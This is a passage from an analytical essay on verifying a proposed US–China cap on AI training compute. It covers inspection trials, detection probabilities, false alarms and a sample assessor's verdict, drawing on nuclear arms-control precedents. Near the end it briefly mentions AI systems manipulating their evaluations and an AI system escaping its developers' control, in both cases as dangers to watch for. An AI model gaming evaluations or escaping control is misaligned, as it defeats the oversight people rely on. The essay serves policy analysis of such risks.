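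The Chinese site should use Huawei chips and the American site Nvidia chips. Software developed to recognise training from the power readings of Nvidia chips may give wrong results on Huawei chips, just as the Nevada formula did for Alaska. A data centre in a third country, such as Switzerland or Singapore, would avoid some arguments about secrecy, but it would not test whether either government lets inspectors in. It could serve as a first attempt if neither government would host a test. The organisers would also need to get export licences early. In 1979 the United States offered to put a seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk and the Soviet Union accepted, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan the United States withheld the equipment under its controls on technology transfer.

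At $2 per chip per hour, 2,560 chips would cost about $10.3 million for 12 weeks. Sixty staff for six months, at $300,000 a year each, would cost another $9 million. The trial should also record how many hours inspectors spend on each case, which determines how many inspectors the treaty needs.

To measure leaks, each host would hide marked secrets in its systems, such as an invented detail of a model's design or false customer records. A separate team from the inspecting country would then try to recover as many as it could from everything the inspectors brought home. Inspectors have secrets too, so the hosts would report what they learned about how sensitive the inspectors' sensors were.

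### What would count as a pass

The two governments should agree on the pass marks before the trial begins. If inspectors catch all 30 cases of one kind, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that they would miss fewer than 10 per cent of similar cases. If they miss one, that figure rises to about 15 per cent. The assessor must judge the four kinds of case separately, because a violator would choose whichever kind the inspectors were worst at catching.

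The trial needs a strict limit on false alarms because the real task is so large. The 3.7 million chips that China declares in the earlier example would make up about 28,900 groups of 128. Even if the trial produced no false alarms in its 120 honest cases, the true rate could be as high as 2.5 per cent, which would mean about 720 false alarms a week. If each took an inspector a day to clear, the United States would need 144 inspectors just to clear them. With 300 honest cases and no false alarms, the highest likely rate would fall to 1 per cent, and the United States would need 58 inspectors. The organisers should run more honest cases, since these need no elaborate deception.

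For the training-cap example, reasonable grounds for going ahead would be:

- no more than a 10 per cent miss rate for each kind of falsehood, with 95 per cent confidence
- detection within 30 days of the start of a deception
- few enough false alarms for the planned inspectors to clear
- no recovery of the marked secrets that each host ranked as most valuable
- the same conclusions from American and Chinese analysts working separately on the same records.

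Negotiations could continue after a failure on one point. If inspectors could not recognise padded jobs, for example, engineers could improve the method and repeat those 30 cases, or negotiators could require operators to leave spare chips switched off.

Passing the trial would still leave doubts about whether the methods work at scale. In 12 weeks each site could do about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, less than half a per cent of the cap, and sensors that work on 1,280 chips may not work on 100,000. A government planning to cheat could also spend years studying the sensors and would learn something about them from the trial itself. The assessor should therefore treat the measured miss rate as the lowest that inspectors are likely to achieve.

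### Why it would not show that hidden sites can be found

The inspectors in this trial know where the data centre is, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that they could find an undeclared one. A test in July 1989 had the same limitation. NRDC scientists measured radiation from a nuclear warhead on the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea, with a detector placed on the missile's launch tube. This was good evidence that a detector could confirm a warhead at close range, but hardly any evidence that the United States could have found one on an unknown ship. A violator who expected inspectors to do well at declared sites would have more reason to build somewhere else.

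Baker and colleagues list several methods for finding undeclared clusters, including inspecting suspicious sites, using documents from companies that supply data centres, and checking building plans for hidden rooms. A trial could test the building-plan checks cheaply by having the host conceal a few racks behind a false wall.

Testing a search across a whole country needs a different exercise. An allied government could secretly install electric heaters in six ordinary warehouses, so that each warehouse draws 7.5 MW, about as much as 5,000 chips, and challenge American agencies to find them within 230 days. China could arrange a similar test for its own agencies. Heaters would not leave the purchase records that real chips do, so the exercise would test images and power data better than it tested chip accounting. Six warehouses would also be too few to estimate the detection rate precisely.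 But if the agencies found none, ministers would know not to rely on images and power data alone.

### Bringing the agreement in by stages

Because trials leave some of these doubts unresolved, the parties may want to apply the treaty gradually, beginning with the duties that the model clause applies provisionally from signature. Ifft calls the promise to respect the 150-kiloton limit an interesting variation on provisional application, but that promise applied the limit without the checks. An AI agreement should start with the checks, so that each side learns what the methods can do while a failure would still do little harm.

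However, delaying the limit gives the parties time to do what it will prohibit. The 150-kiloton ceiling took effect 21 months after signature, and both countries could test larger warheads in the interval. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory later testified that these tests had provided enough data to certify the yields of new American strategic warheads. A one-year delay to the training cap would likewise give a company with 100,000 chips time to finish a model above it. The parties should therefore promise at signature not to begin any run above the cap while the trials continue. Nobody could verify this promise well at first, but a breach would be easier to detect as the declarations and sensors arrived.

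The parties could also start with a high training cap and lower it later. In the 1980s, some American analysts suggested a 10-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, which existing instruments could check, together with a network designed to monitor tests of 1 or 2 kilotons. The parties would lower the limit once the network had been shown to work. If the training cap began at 10^28 FLOP, ten times its final level, a violator would need ten times as long to exceed it with the same hidden chips. Even a million chips would take 289 days, and 30,000 would take 26 years. But companies could openly train models with ten times as much compute as the final cap allows, and the parties could not undo that later.

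Any temporary stage needs an end date, or it may last as long as the one that began in 1976. The treaty could lower the cap to 10^27 FLOP after 18 months unless a party's assessor publicly reported that a named method had failed its agreed test.

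## Reaching a verdict on whether compliance can be monitored

After the trials, the assessor has to combine the results with what the agencies know about finding hidden sites and give ministers and legislators an answer they can use. The answer depends partly on the evidence and partly on how much undetected cheating the government will accept. In American arms control, people have demanded certainty, "adequate" verification or "effective" verification.

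### Certainty, adequacy and effectiveness

Evidence can prove a violation but can never prove that nothing is hidden, as the physicist Allan Krass (1985) points out in *Verification*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Some American critics of arms control liked to say that they had never found anything the Soviets had successfully hidden, which is true by definition. Krass also describes how Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, had to defend the word "adequately" to a senator. The senator asked how Mrs Brown would feel if her husband told her he had been adequately faithful, and Brown replied that it would depend on the alternative. Krass thinks the senator was demanding something impossible. If the assessor in the training-cap example had to be certain, it would have to rule out every warehouse in China, and the treaty could never take effect.

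The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations asked for "adequate" verification. Brown explained the idea when he testified on SALT II, the 1979 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. He argued that the Soviet Union was in a "double bind" because small-scale cheating would bring too little military advantage to be worth the political risk, and the United States would detect large-scale cheating in time to respond. Officials expressed adequacy as a level of confidence, from high to very low, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

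Ronald Reagan's administration changed the standard for verification from "adequate" to "effective". Derek Leebaert argued in the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* that the assumptions behind the old standard had failed, because the Soviet Union had not been deterred from cheating and its violations often did matter militarily. Paul Nitze, a veteran negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect any "militarily significant" violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. In the hearings on the START treaty, Secretary of State James Baker added that it should reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, calls this the "Nitze-Baker standard" and considers it the nearest thing to an official test.

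Nitze's definition of "effective" is almost the same as Brown's explanation of "adequate", and Krass dismisses the change of word as mostly symbolic. Baker's addition does make a difference, because it requires the agencies to notice small violations that form a pattern.

| Standard | What it would let pass in the training-cap example |
|---|---|
| Certainty | Nothing, not even one missing chip |
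| Adequate | A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, which would need 79 years to reach the cap |
| Effective | One such cluster, but not a series of them or repeated late declarations |

Brown's double bind is less reassuring for AI than it was for missiles, because it depended on both sides already having so many weapons that a few more would hardly matter. Ford similarly argues, about a proposed ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, that 30 extra bombs would not transform China's position if it already had 200 or 300, but even one would matter a great deal in Iran. The training cap resembles the Iranian case, since the treaty is meant to prevent even a single model above the cap. The 30,000 hidden chips that the agencies have to find are only about 0.15 per cent of the world's stock.

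Percentages can therefore mislead. Krass discusses a proposal to treat a ban on making bomb material as adequately verifiable if inspectors could detect secret production of more than 10 per cent of the American stockpile over ten years. Just 1 per cent of that stockpile was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown predicted that a president who accepted such a margin would end up on the front page of *The New York Times*. Similarly, 1 per cent of the world's AI chips is about 200,000 chips, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in 145 days.

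The government must also choose how likely detection has to be. David Hafemeister, a physicist who worked on the ratification of several treaties, writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* that American intelligence agencies use "high confidence" for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation, "medium" for 50 per cent and "low" for 10 per cent. Krass notes that a worried government may want 90 per cent, although a 30 per cent chance of being caught might be enough to deter cheating. The right figure depends on how hostile the two sides are, so the government should give the assessor a figure before the work begins.

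The Foreign Service Journal's *The Importance of Verification* (2009) proposes three questions. Can the United States and its allies detect cheating better than the other side can hide it? Does the treaty meet American needs, given the other parties' records and the consequences of a violation? Could the United States reverse the damage in time? An assessor can answer the first, but the other two depend largely on political judgement.

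### Sources that fail together

The probabilities in the rest of this sample verdict are illustrative. Suppose the assessor has read the classified evidence on the hardest case, 30,000 hidden chips in six buildings. The assessor gives satellite images a 40 per cent chance of revealing the violation in time, chip accounts 30 per cent, and informants and intercepts together 50 per cent. If the three sources are independent, the chance that at least one reveals it in time is 1 − (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5), or 79 per cent.

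As in the earlier calculation, however, a skilled violator might defeat all three. China could put the computers in existing buildings on army bases, use domestic chips that never entered the accounts, and staff the project with carefully chosen officers. Let s be the share of possible violations that fall into such a blind spot. If each source still has the same average chance of success, p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the sources are independent outside the blind spot, the combined chance is

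(1 − s) × [1 − (1 − p₁/(1 − s))(1 − p₂/(1 − s))(1 − p₃/(1 − s))].

The right-hand column of the table shows how likely cheating can be before joining stops being worthwhile. The values come from the formula at the beginning of this reference, on the assumption that the harm from an unnoticed breach is ten times the benefit of mutual restraint.

| Violations that no source can detect | Combined chance of detection | Joining pays if the chance of cheating is below |
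|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 32% |
| 10% | 75% | 29% |
| 30% | 65% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% |

In the last row, informants and intercepts catch every violation outside the blind spot, so the other two sources add nothing. A senator who put the chance of cheating at 25 per cent would support the treaty on the figures in the first row and oppose it on those in the third, although no individual source is worse in the third row.

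The assessor can look for blind spots by listing what each source depends on. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification as "largely independent", but a small, loyal team could largely defeat the three that rely on people. Two other layers, network taps and power sensors, would rely on trusted computers for analysis, so a flaw in those computers could undermine both.

Assuming that the steps in evasion are independent can make evasion look harder than it is. Hafemeister lists six things a state must do to hide a nuclear test, such as trapping the radioactive gas and concealing the excavated rock. If the six are independent, a state with a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each would have about a 50 per cent chance of hiding one test and a 15 per cent chance of hiding three. But a state that is good at one is probably good at the others. The calculation is also less reassuring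 for AI than for nuclear tests, because a weapons designer needs several tests to change a design, while an AI developer may need only one successful training run.

### What an alarm means

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that China is cheating in a given year, a 79 per cent chance that cheating triggers an alarm, and a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in an honest year. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm means cheating is

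(0.05 × 0.79) ÷ (0.05 × 0.79 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 29 per cent.

If China cheated in 50 years out of 1,000, and monitoring raised an alarm in about 80 per cent of those years and in 10 per cent of the honest ones, there would be about 40 true alarms and 95 false ones. Most alarms would therefore be false even with fairly good monitoring. A year without an alarm would still reduce the chance that China had cheated that year from 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent.

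Making the system more sensitive does not solve this problem. If it caught 90 per cent of violations but raised false alarms in 30 per cent of honest years, only 14 per cent of alarms would be due to cheating. Krass warns that governments inevitably get more false alarms if they insist on catching every minor breach.

If the chance of cheating is 29 per cent, an accusation would probably be wrong, but the risk is far too high to ignore. The United States needs a second check that uses different evidence. If this check confirms 80 per cent of real violations and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of false alarms, a positive result raises the chance of cheating to 87 per cent. A negative result lowers it to 8 per cent, which is still above the original 5 per cent chance, so analysts should keep watching the site.

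The follow-up has to fit within the 90 days that governments are assumed to need for confirming a violation and responding to it. A possible timetable is:

- By day 10, analysts who did not raise the alarm examine it using new evidence.
- By day 25, China answers a private question put to it through a joint commission.
- By day 45, inspectors visit the suspected site, or the joint technical body re-runs the disputed records.
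- By day 60, the US government decides whether China has broken the treaty, which leaves 30 days to act.

The dispute over a Russian missile shows why these deadlines matter. The United States began raising its concerns under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2013 but did not call a meeting of the treaty's Special Verification Commission to discuss them until October 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) suggested that the commission arrange for American experts to examine the missile. They could have checked features that determine its range, such as the size of the fuel tanks, while Russia concealed the rest. An AI commission could likewise arrange a check on one disputed fact, such as how many chips a building contains, without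 inspecting every record.

China might also refuse the visit. Baker and colleagues suggest defining a refusal as a procedural violation and presuming a substantive one. The definition is sensible, but the presumption should be open to challenge, because a state may have other secrets in the building. If China refuses, it should have to offer another way of settling the question by the same deadline.

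### A sample verdict

In this sample, written by the author, an American assessor judges how well the United States could monitor China. A Chinese assessor would judge how well China could monitor the United States. The government has asked for a 90 per cent chance of detecting each significant violation in time. The figures for treaty access assume that the stated conditions are met.

| Claim | Present means | With treaty access | Finding |
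|---|---|---|---|
| Declared sites contain the chips that China lists | 40% | 95% | Can be monitored |
| No new, undeclared building contains 100,000 chips | 80% | 90% | Can be monitored if condition A is met |
| No training run at a declared site exceeds 10^27 FLOP | 20% | 90% | Can be monitored if condition B is met |
| No Chinese training run on chips rented abroad exceeds 10^27 FLOP | 30% | 90% | Can be monitored if condition C is met |
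| No 30,000-chip cluster is hidden in six buildings | 50% | 65% | Cannot be monitored to the required standard |

> The assessor assumed that China would use any method of concealment, including those the treaty forbids. Condition A requires US agencies to photograph every large new building in China monthly and examine the images within two weeks. Condition B requires a working neutral data centre, inspection methods that have passed the agreed trial, and a register of China's existing large models, so that China cannot claim that a forbidden model is older than the treaty. Condition C requires the main countries that rent chips to Chinese companies to make cloud providers identify their customers, and to give inspectors the records. Confidence is high in the first finding, which relies on physical counts, moderate in the second, and low in the third and fourth, because nobody has yet met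 conditions B and C. Confidence is also low in the estimated 65 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster, which could reasonably be from 50 to 79 per cent. The report is unfavourable overall, because a determined violator would choose the hidden cluster, but the articles on declarations could take effect now. Two of the seven members dissent on the chance of finding the hidden cluster. One puts it at 50 per cent, because a project run by the army could defeat every source, and the other puts it at 79 per cent, because they consider the sources independent. The public version contains the findings, conditions, ranges and dissents, and a classified annex gives the estimate for each source and the evidence behind it. This report expires after twelve months, but the assessor will revise it sooner if the United States loses an important source, if a new training method halves the compute needed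 for a given ability, or if a declared facility refuses access.

Under the model clause, the Senate could vote to proceed despite this report. A senator who accepted the 65 per cent estimate and thought there was a 10 per cent chance of Chinese cheating would have a good case for voting yes.

The registration requirement in condition B comes from a problem with the proposed ban on making bomb material. According to the Foreign Service Journal, material produced before the ban would remain legal, so even intrusive inspections would do little good if nobody could tell legal material from illegal. An inspector who found a model above the cap would have the same difficulty if nobody had recorded which models already existed.

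There is a precedent for a public version. In October 1979, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) publicly summarized the committee's work on monitoring SALT II. The Carter administration quickly cited the findings in the White House's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) to support its view that the treaty was adequately verifiable. Governments will put the best interpretation on such a document, so it should include the dissents.

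Krass thinks some secrecy about monitoring helps to deter cheating, because a violator cannot be sure what the other side can see. But Paul Warnke, who had been the chief American negotiator on SALT II, suspected that the Soviet Union underestimated American monitoring and would have been more afraid to cheat if it had known more. In line with Warnke's view, the sample verdict discloses overall monitoring capability, but it keeps the estimates for individual sources secret because they would show a violator which source to avoid.

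Losing an important source of intelligence is a realistic reason to reassess the verdict. In early 1979, the United States lost two CIA listening posts in Iran that had monitored Soviet missile tests. Time's *The fate of SALT II may depend on "verification"* attributed much of the Senate's concern about verification to this loss. The Press (1979), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that the CIA's director said replacing the posts' capabilities would take five years.

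Verification can also lapse before the limit it supports. The 2002 Moscow Treaty on nuclear warheads relied on the verification system of the START treaty, which was due to expire three years before the new limits took effect. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The New START Treaty* (2010) reports that Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, assured senators that there was "plenty of time" to deal with the gap. START expired in December 2009 with no replacement ready. Under the INF Treaty, on-site inspections ended in 2001, but the ban on missiles continued until 2019. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that this left the treaty vulnerable to violation. An AI treaty should therefore suspend the cap, or require a new vote on it, if inspections end.

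### How assessments go wrong

People who oppose an agreement for other reasons can demand a level of verification that they know the other side won't accept. Richard Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspections if the Soviet Union proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. According to Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, Nixon must have known that the demand had little chance of success. The Reagan administration said a ban on anti-satellite weapons would be unverifiable, but an analysis that Krass quotes concluded that many administration officials opposed any such ban on principle.

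Some demands for better verification are sincere. An assessor can't tell which ones, but it can test critics' claims. In the 1999 debate on the test ban, Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader, claimed that a country could hide a 70-kiloton explosion in an underground cavity. Hafemeister calculated that the cavity would have to be 200 metres across, the height of a 50-storey building, and a kilometre underground, and nobody has ever built one like that. He argues in *Summing Up*, based on his experience with three earlier treaties, that presenting technical issues early greatly reduces the politics around them during ratification.

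Political pressure can also produce a favourable verdict. Krass reports that a former White House official said they were told to adjust estimates of Soviet submarine production so that the Soviet proposals in the SALT I talks fell in the middle of the range. In 2009, Ford described conservatives' fears that the Obama administration would press its verification experts to declare the proposed ban on making bomb material verifiable. The experts reported to Rose Gottemoeller, who was due to help negotiate the treaty and would then be legally required to tell Congress whether it could be verified. An assessor outside the negotiating ministry would face less such pressure.

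A new government can reach a different verdict on the same evidence. According to SIPRI, three administrations gave the SALT agreements excellent compliance reports, and the Reagan administration then rejected them on the same evidence. This is a good reason to publish the estimated chance of detection with the verdict, because a new government would then have to explain whether it disagreed with the estimate or wanted a higher chance of detection.

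An inspection system can create false confidence. The Foreign Service Journal uses the term "feel-good verification" for inspections that have almost no chance of finding a violation. Such inspections may persuade a government that it has removed a threat and discourage it from preparing other defences. In the training-cap example, six visits a year to every declared data centre might reassure the public without making the hidden cluster easier to find.

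Detecting a violation is also different from enforcing the agreement. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a critique of SALT II, argues that interpreting the evidence and acting on it pose more serious problems than collecting it. The INF dispute supports this view. The United States detected the Russian missile but could not persuade Russia to give it up, and the treaty ended in 2019. Enforcement may also be expensive for countries that have complied. The Foreign Service Journal gives the example of European, Russian and Chinese companies that would lose business if their governments stopped trading with Iran.

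Nitze's standard makes it easy to confuse detection with enforcement, because it requires that violations be detected in time for an effective response. The assessor needs to know how long a response would take but should not predict whether the president would be willing to act. Ministers should explain separately how they would respond to a violation, for example by cutting off chip sales or letting American companies exceed the cap, and how much each response would reduce the violator's advantage.

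Finally, technology can make a careful verdict obsolete. The verification measures in the arms agreements of 1972 and 1974 relied largely on experience from the late 1960s, according to a declassified paper released in 2025 by the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites. Krass worried that states were becoming better at hiding weapons than others were at finding them, because the weapons had become more mobile. Old verdicts can also be too pessimistic. The Arms Control Association's *Editor's Note* argues that better detection had removed the technical basis for one of the main 1999 objections to the test ban. John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed reviewing that treaty's value every ten years, an interval that would be far too long for a training cap.

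### Waiting while AI advances

The main objection to requiring a verdict first is that AI keeps advancing while governments build data centres, train inspectors and argue about probabilities. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same dispute about nuclear weapons in 1946. The American delegate, Bernard Baruch, wanted a working system of control before the United States gave up its weapons. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and working out the controls afterwards. Another Soviet diplomat later compared the American approach to arguing over which mothballs to use on a bearskin while the bear was still alive in the woods. Krass imagines the Americans replying that it would be sensible to find out whether anyone can preserve the skin before shooting the bear.

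Waiting can make verification harder as well as easier. At the threefold annual gain assumed earlier, work that would take 30,000 hidden chips 965 days at the start could take them about 107 days two years later. Better inspection methods might not offset that speedup.

If nobody can check compliance with an agreement, it may restrain only those who choose to obey it. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint makes sense for either country only if it is confident enough that the other is also restrained. One country may also be more tempted to cheat than the other. An American company that exceeded the cap would have to worry about journalists, lawsuits and employees who talk, while a project run by the Chinese army would face fewer of these risks. The Chinese government might reply that the United States could run a secret military project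 too.

The formula behind the last column of the earlier table shows when waiting makes sense. The value of joining is

(1 − q)B − q(1 − d)L,

where B is the benefit of mutual restraint, L the loss from an unnoticed breach, q the chance of cheating and d the chance of timely detection. Suppose that q is 20 per cent, L is ten times B, and both are amounts per year. With a 65 per cent chance of detection, joining is worth 0.1B a year. If a year's work raises the chance to 85 per cent, it is worth 0.5B a year. In this case the parties should join now and improve verification later, because waiting would give up a small benefit in the first year. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, joining costs 0.2B in the first year, and they should wait unless joining is what makes the improvement possible.

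So the objection to delay is strong when verification is already fairly good or cheating is unlikely, and weak when a rival is quite likely to cheat and would probably escape notice. Deterrence is another reason to join early, but an unnoticed breach may become more dangerous as AI advances, which is a reason for caution. The calculation also shows why an assessor should give a probability. Ministers could not tell whether to wait if they were told only that verification was "inadequate".

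Those judging whether compliance can be monitored also have to consider what would happen without a treaty. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee quotes General Kevin Chilton, who commanded US nuclear forces, as saying that without New START the United States would have neither limits on Russian weapons nor insight into them. In 1979 the Senate's intelligence committee found that SALT II would make Soviet forces easier to monitor, and that without it the Soviet Union could conceal much more. A speaker at a US House hearing made a similar argument about the INF Treaty, claiming that violations were easier to expose and reverse within the treaty than without it.

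The National Academy of Sciences panel that reviewed the nuclear test ban in 2002 compared the worst cases with and without the treaty. Without it, many more of America's adversaries might develop sophisticated nuclear weapons. The panel concluded that this would be far more dangerous than some states secretly running tests too small for monitoring to detect while the treaty was in force.

These comparisons apply only partly to a training cap. Hafemeister notes that hardly anyone expected the United States to resume nuclear testing, so joining the test ban would have required it to give up little. But American AI companies might well exceed 10^27 FLOP without a treaty. The side that obeyed the cap would give up something significant, so the case for joining without good verification is weaker.

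### Narrower agreements, and agreements without verification

The sample verdict suggests which promises could take effect first. The United States could already check the number of chips at declared sites, so an interim agreement could consist of declarations and visits alone. Once condition A was met, a second agreement could cover only new buildings with at least 100,000 chips. It would leave out the smaller hidden cluster, and ministers should say so openly.

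Wagman suggests agreeing in advance on signs of danger that would oblige both countries to slow or pause particular kinds of development. Her examples include rapid growth in AI systems' ability to do AI research on their own, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, and unusual increases in computing. Such an agreement may be easier to negotiate because it would not permanently limit the pace of development. But most of these signs would appear first inside a company, and only the increase in computing is likely to be visible from outside. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and to have serious enough consequences that compliance is the rational choice. An assessor would still have to judge whether each warning sign met that test.

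Negotiators should not narrow an agreement too far to make it easy to check. Krass warned in 1985 that accepting only unambiguously verifiable treaties would rule out bans on chemical weapons and nuclear tests. Governments agreed on both bans in the 1990s. A cap on the number of chips in one building would be easier to verify than a cap on training, but a company could obey it and still do the same training by splitting its chips between two buildings.

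Some agreements are worth having even if nobody can verify them. The George W. Bush administration concluded that a ban on making bomb material could not be effectively verified, but still proposed a treaty because it would establish a norm. The Foreign Service Journal advises officials to say when effective verification is unattainable, but accepts that the United States may pursue the agreement anyway. Leebaert (1987) wanted negotiators to tell Congress what they could not verify and let it decide whether the agreement was acceptable. Legislators may also reject a treaty they consider verifiable. Senator Barry Goldwater judged SALT II adequately verifiable but still planned to vote against it, according to Aviation Week & Space Technology's *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*.

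The 1972 ban on biological weapons shows both the case for unverified agreements and their danger. The United States had already decided in 1969 to give up such weapons, so complying required little further change. But the Soviet Union joined the ban and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme for nearly two decades, and the treaty did not protect the United States from it.

Ministers can ask whether their country would keep a promise even if it learned that the other side was breaking it. The United States has its own reasons to keep humans in control of nuclear launches and to warn China about an AI system that has escaped its developers' control, whatever Beijing does. It could sensibly make those promises without verification. But if an American company learned that a Chinese rival had secretly trained a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, it would press Washington to let it do the same,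 so a cap on training at that level needs verification.
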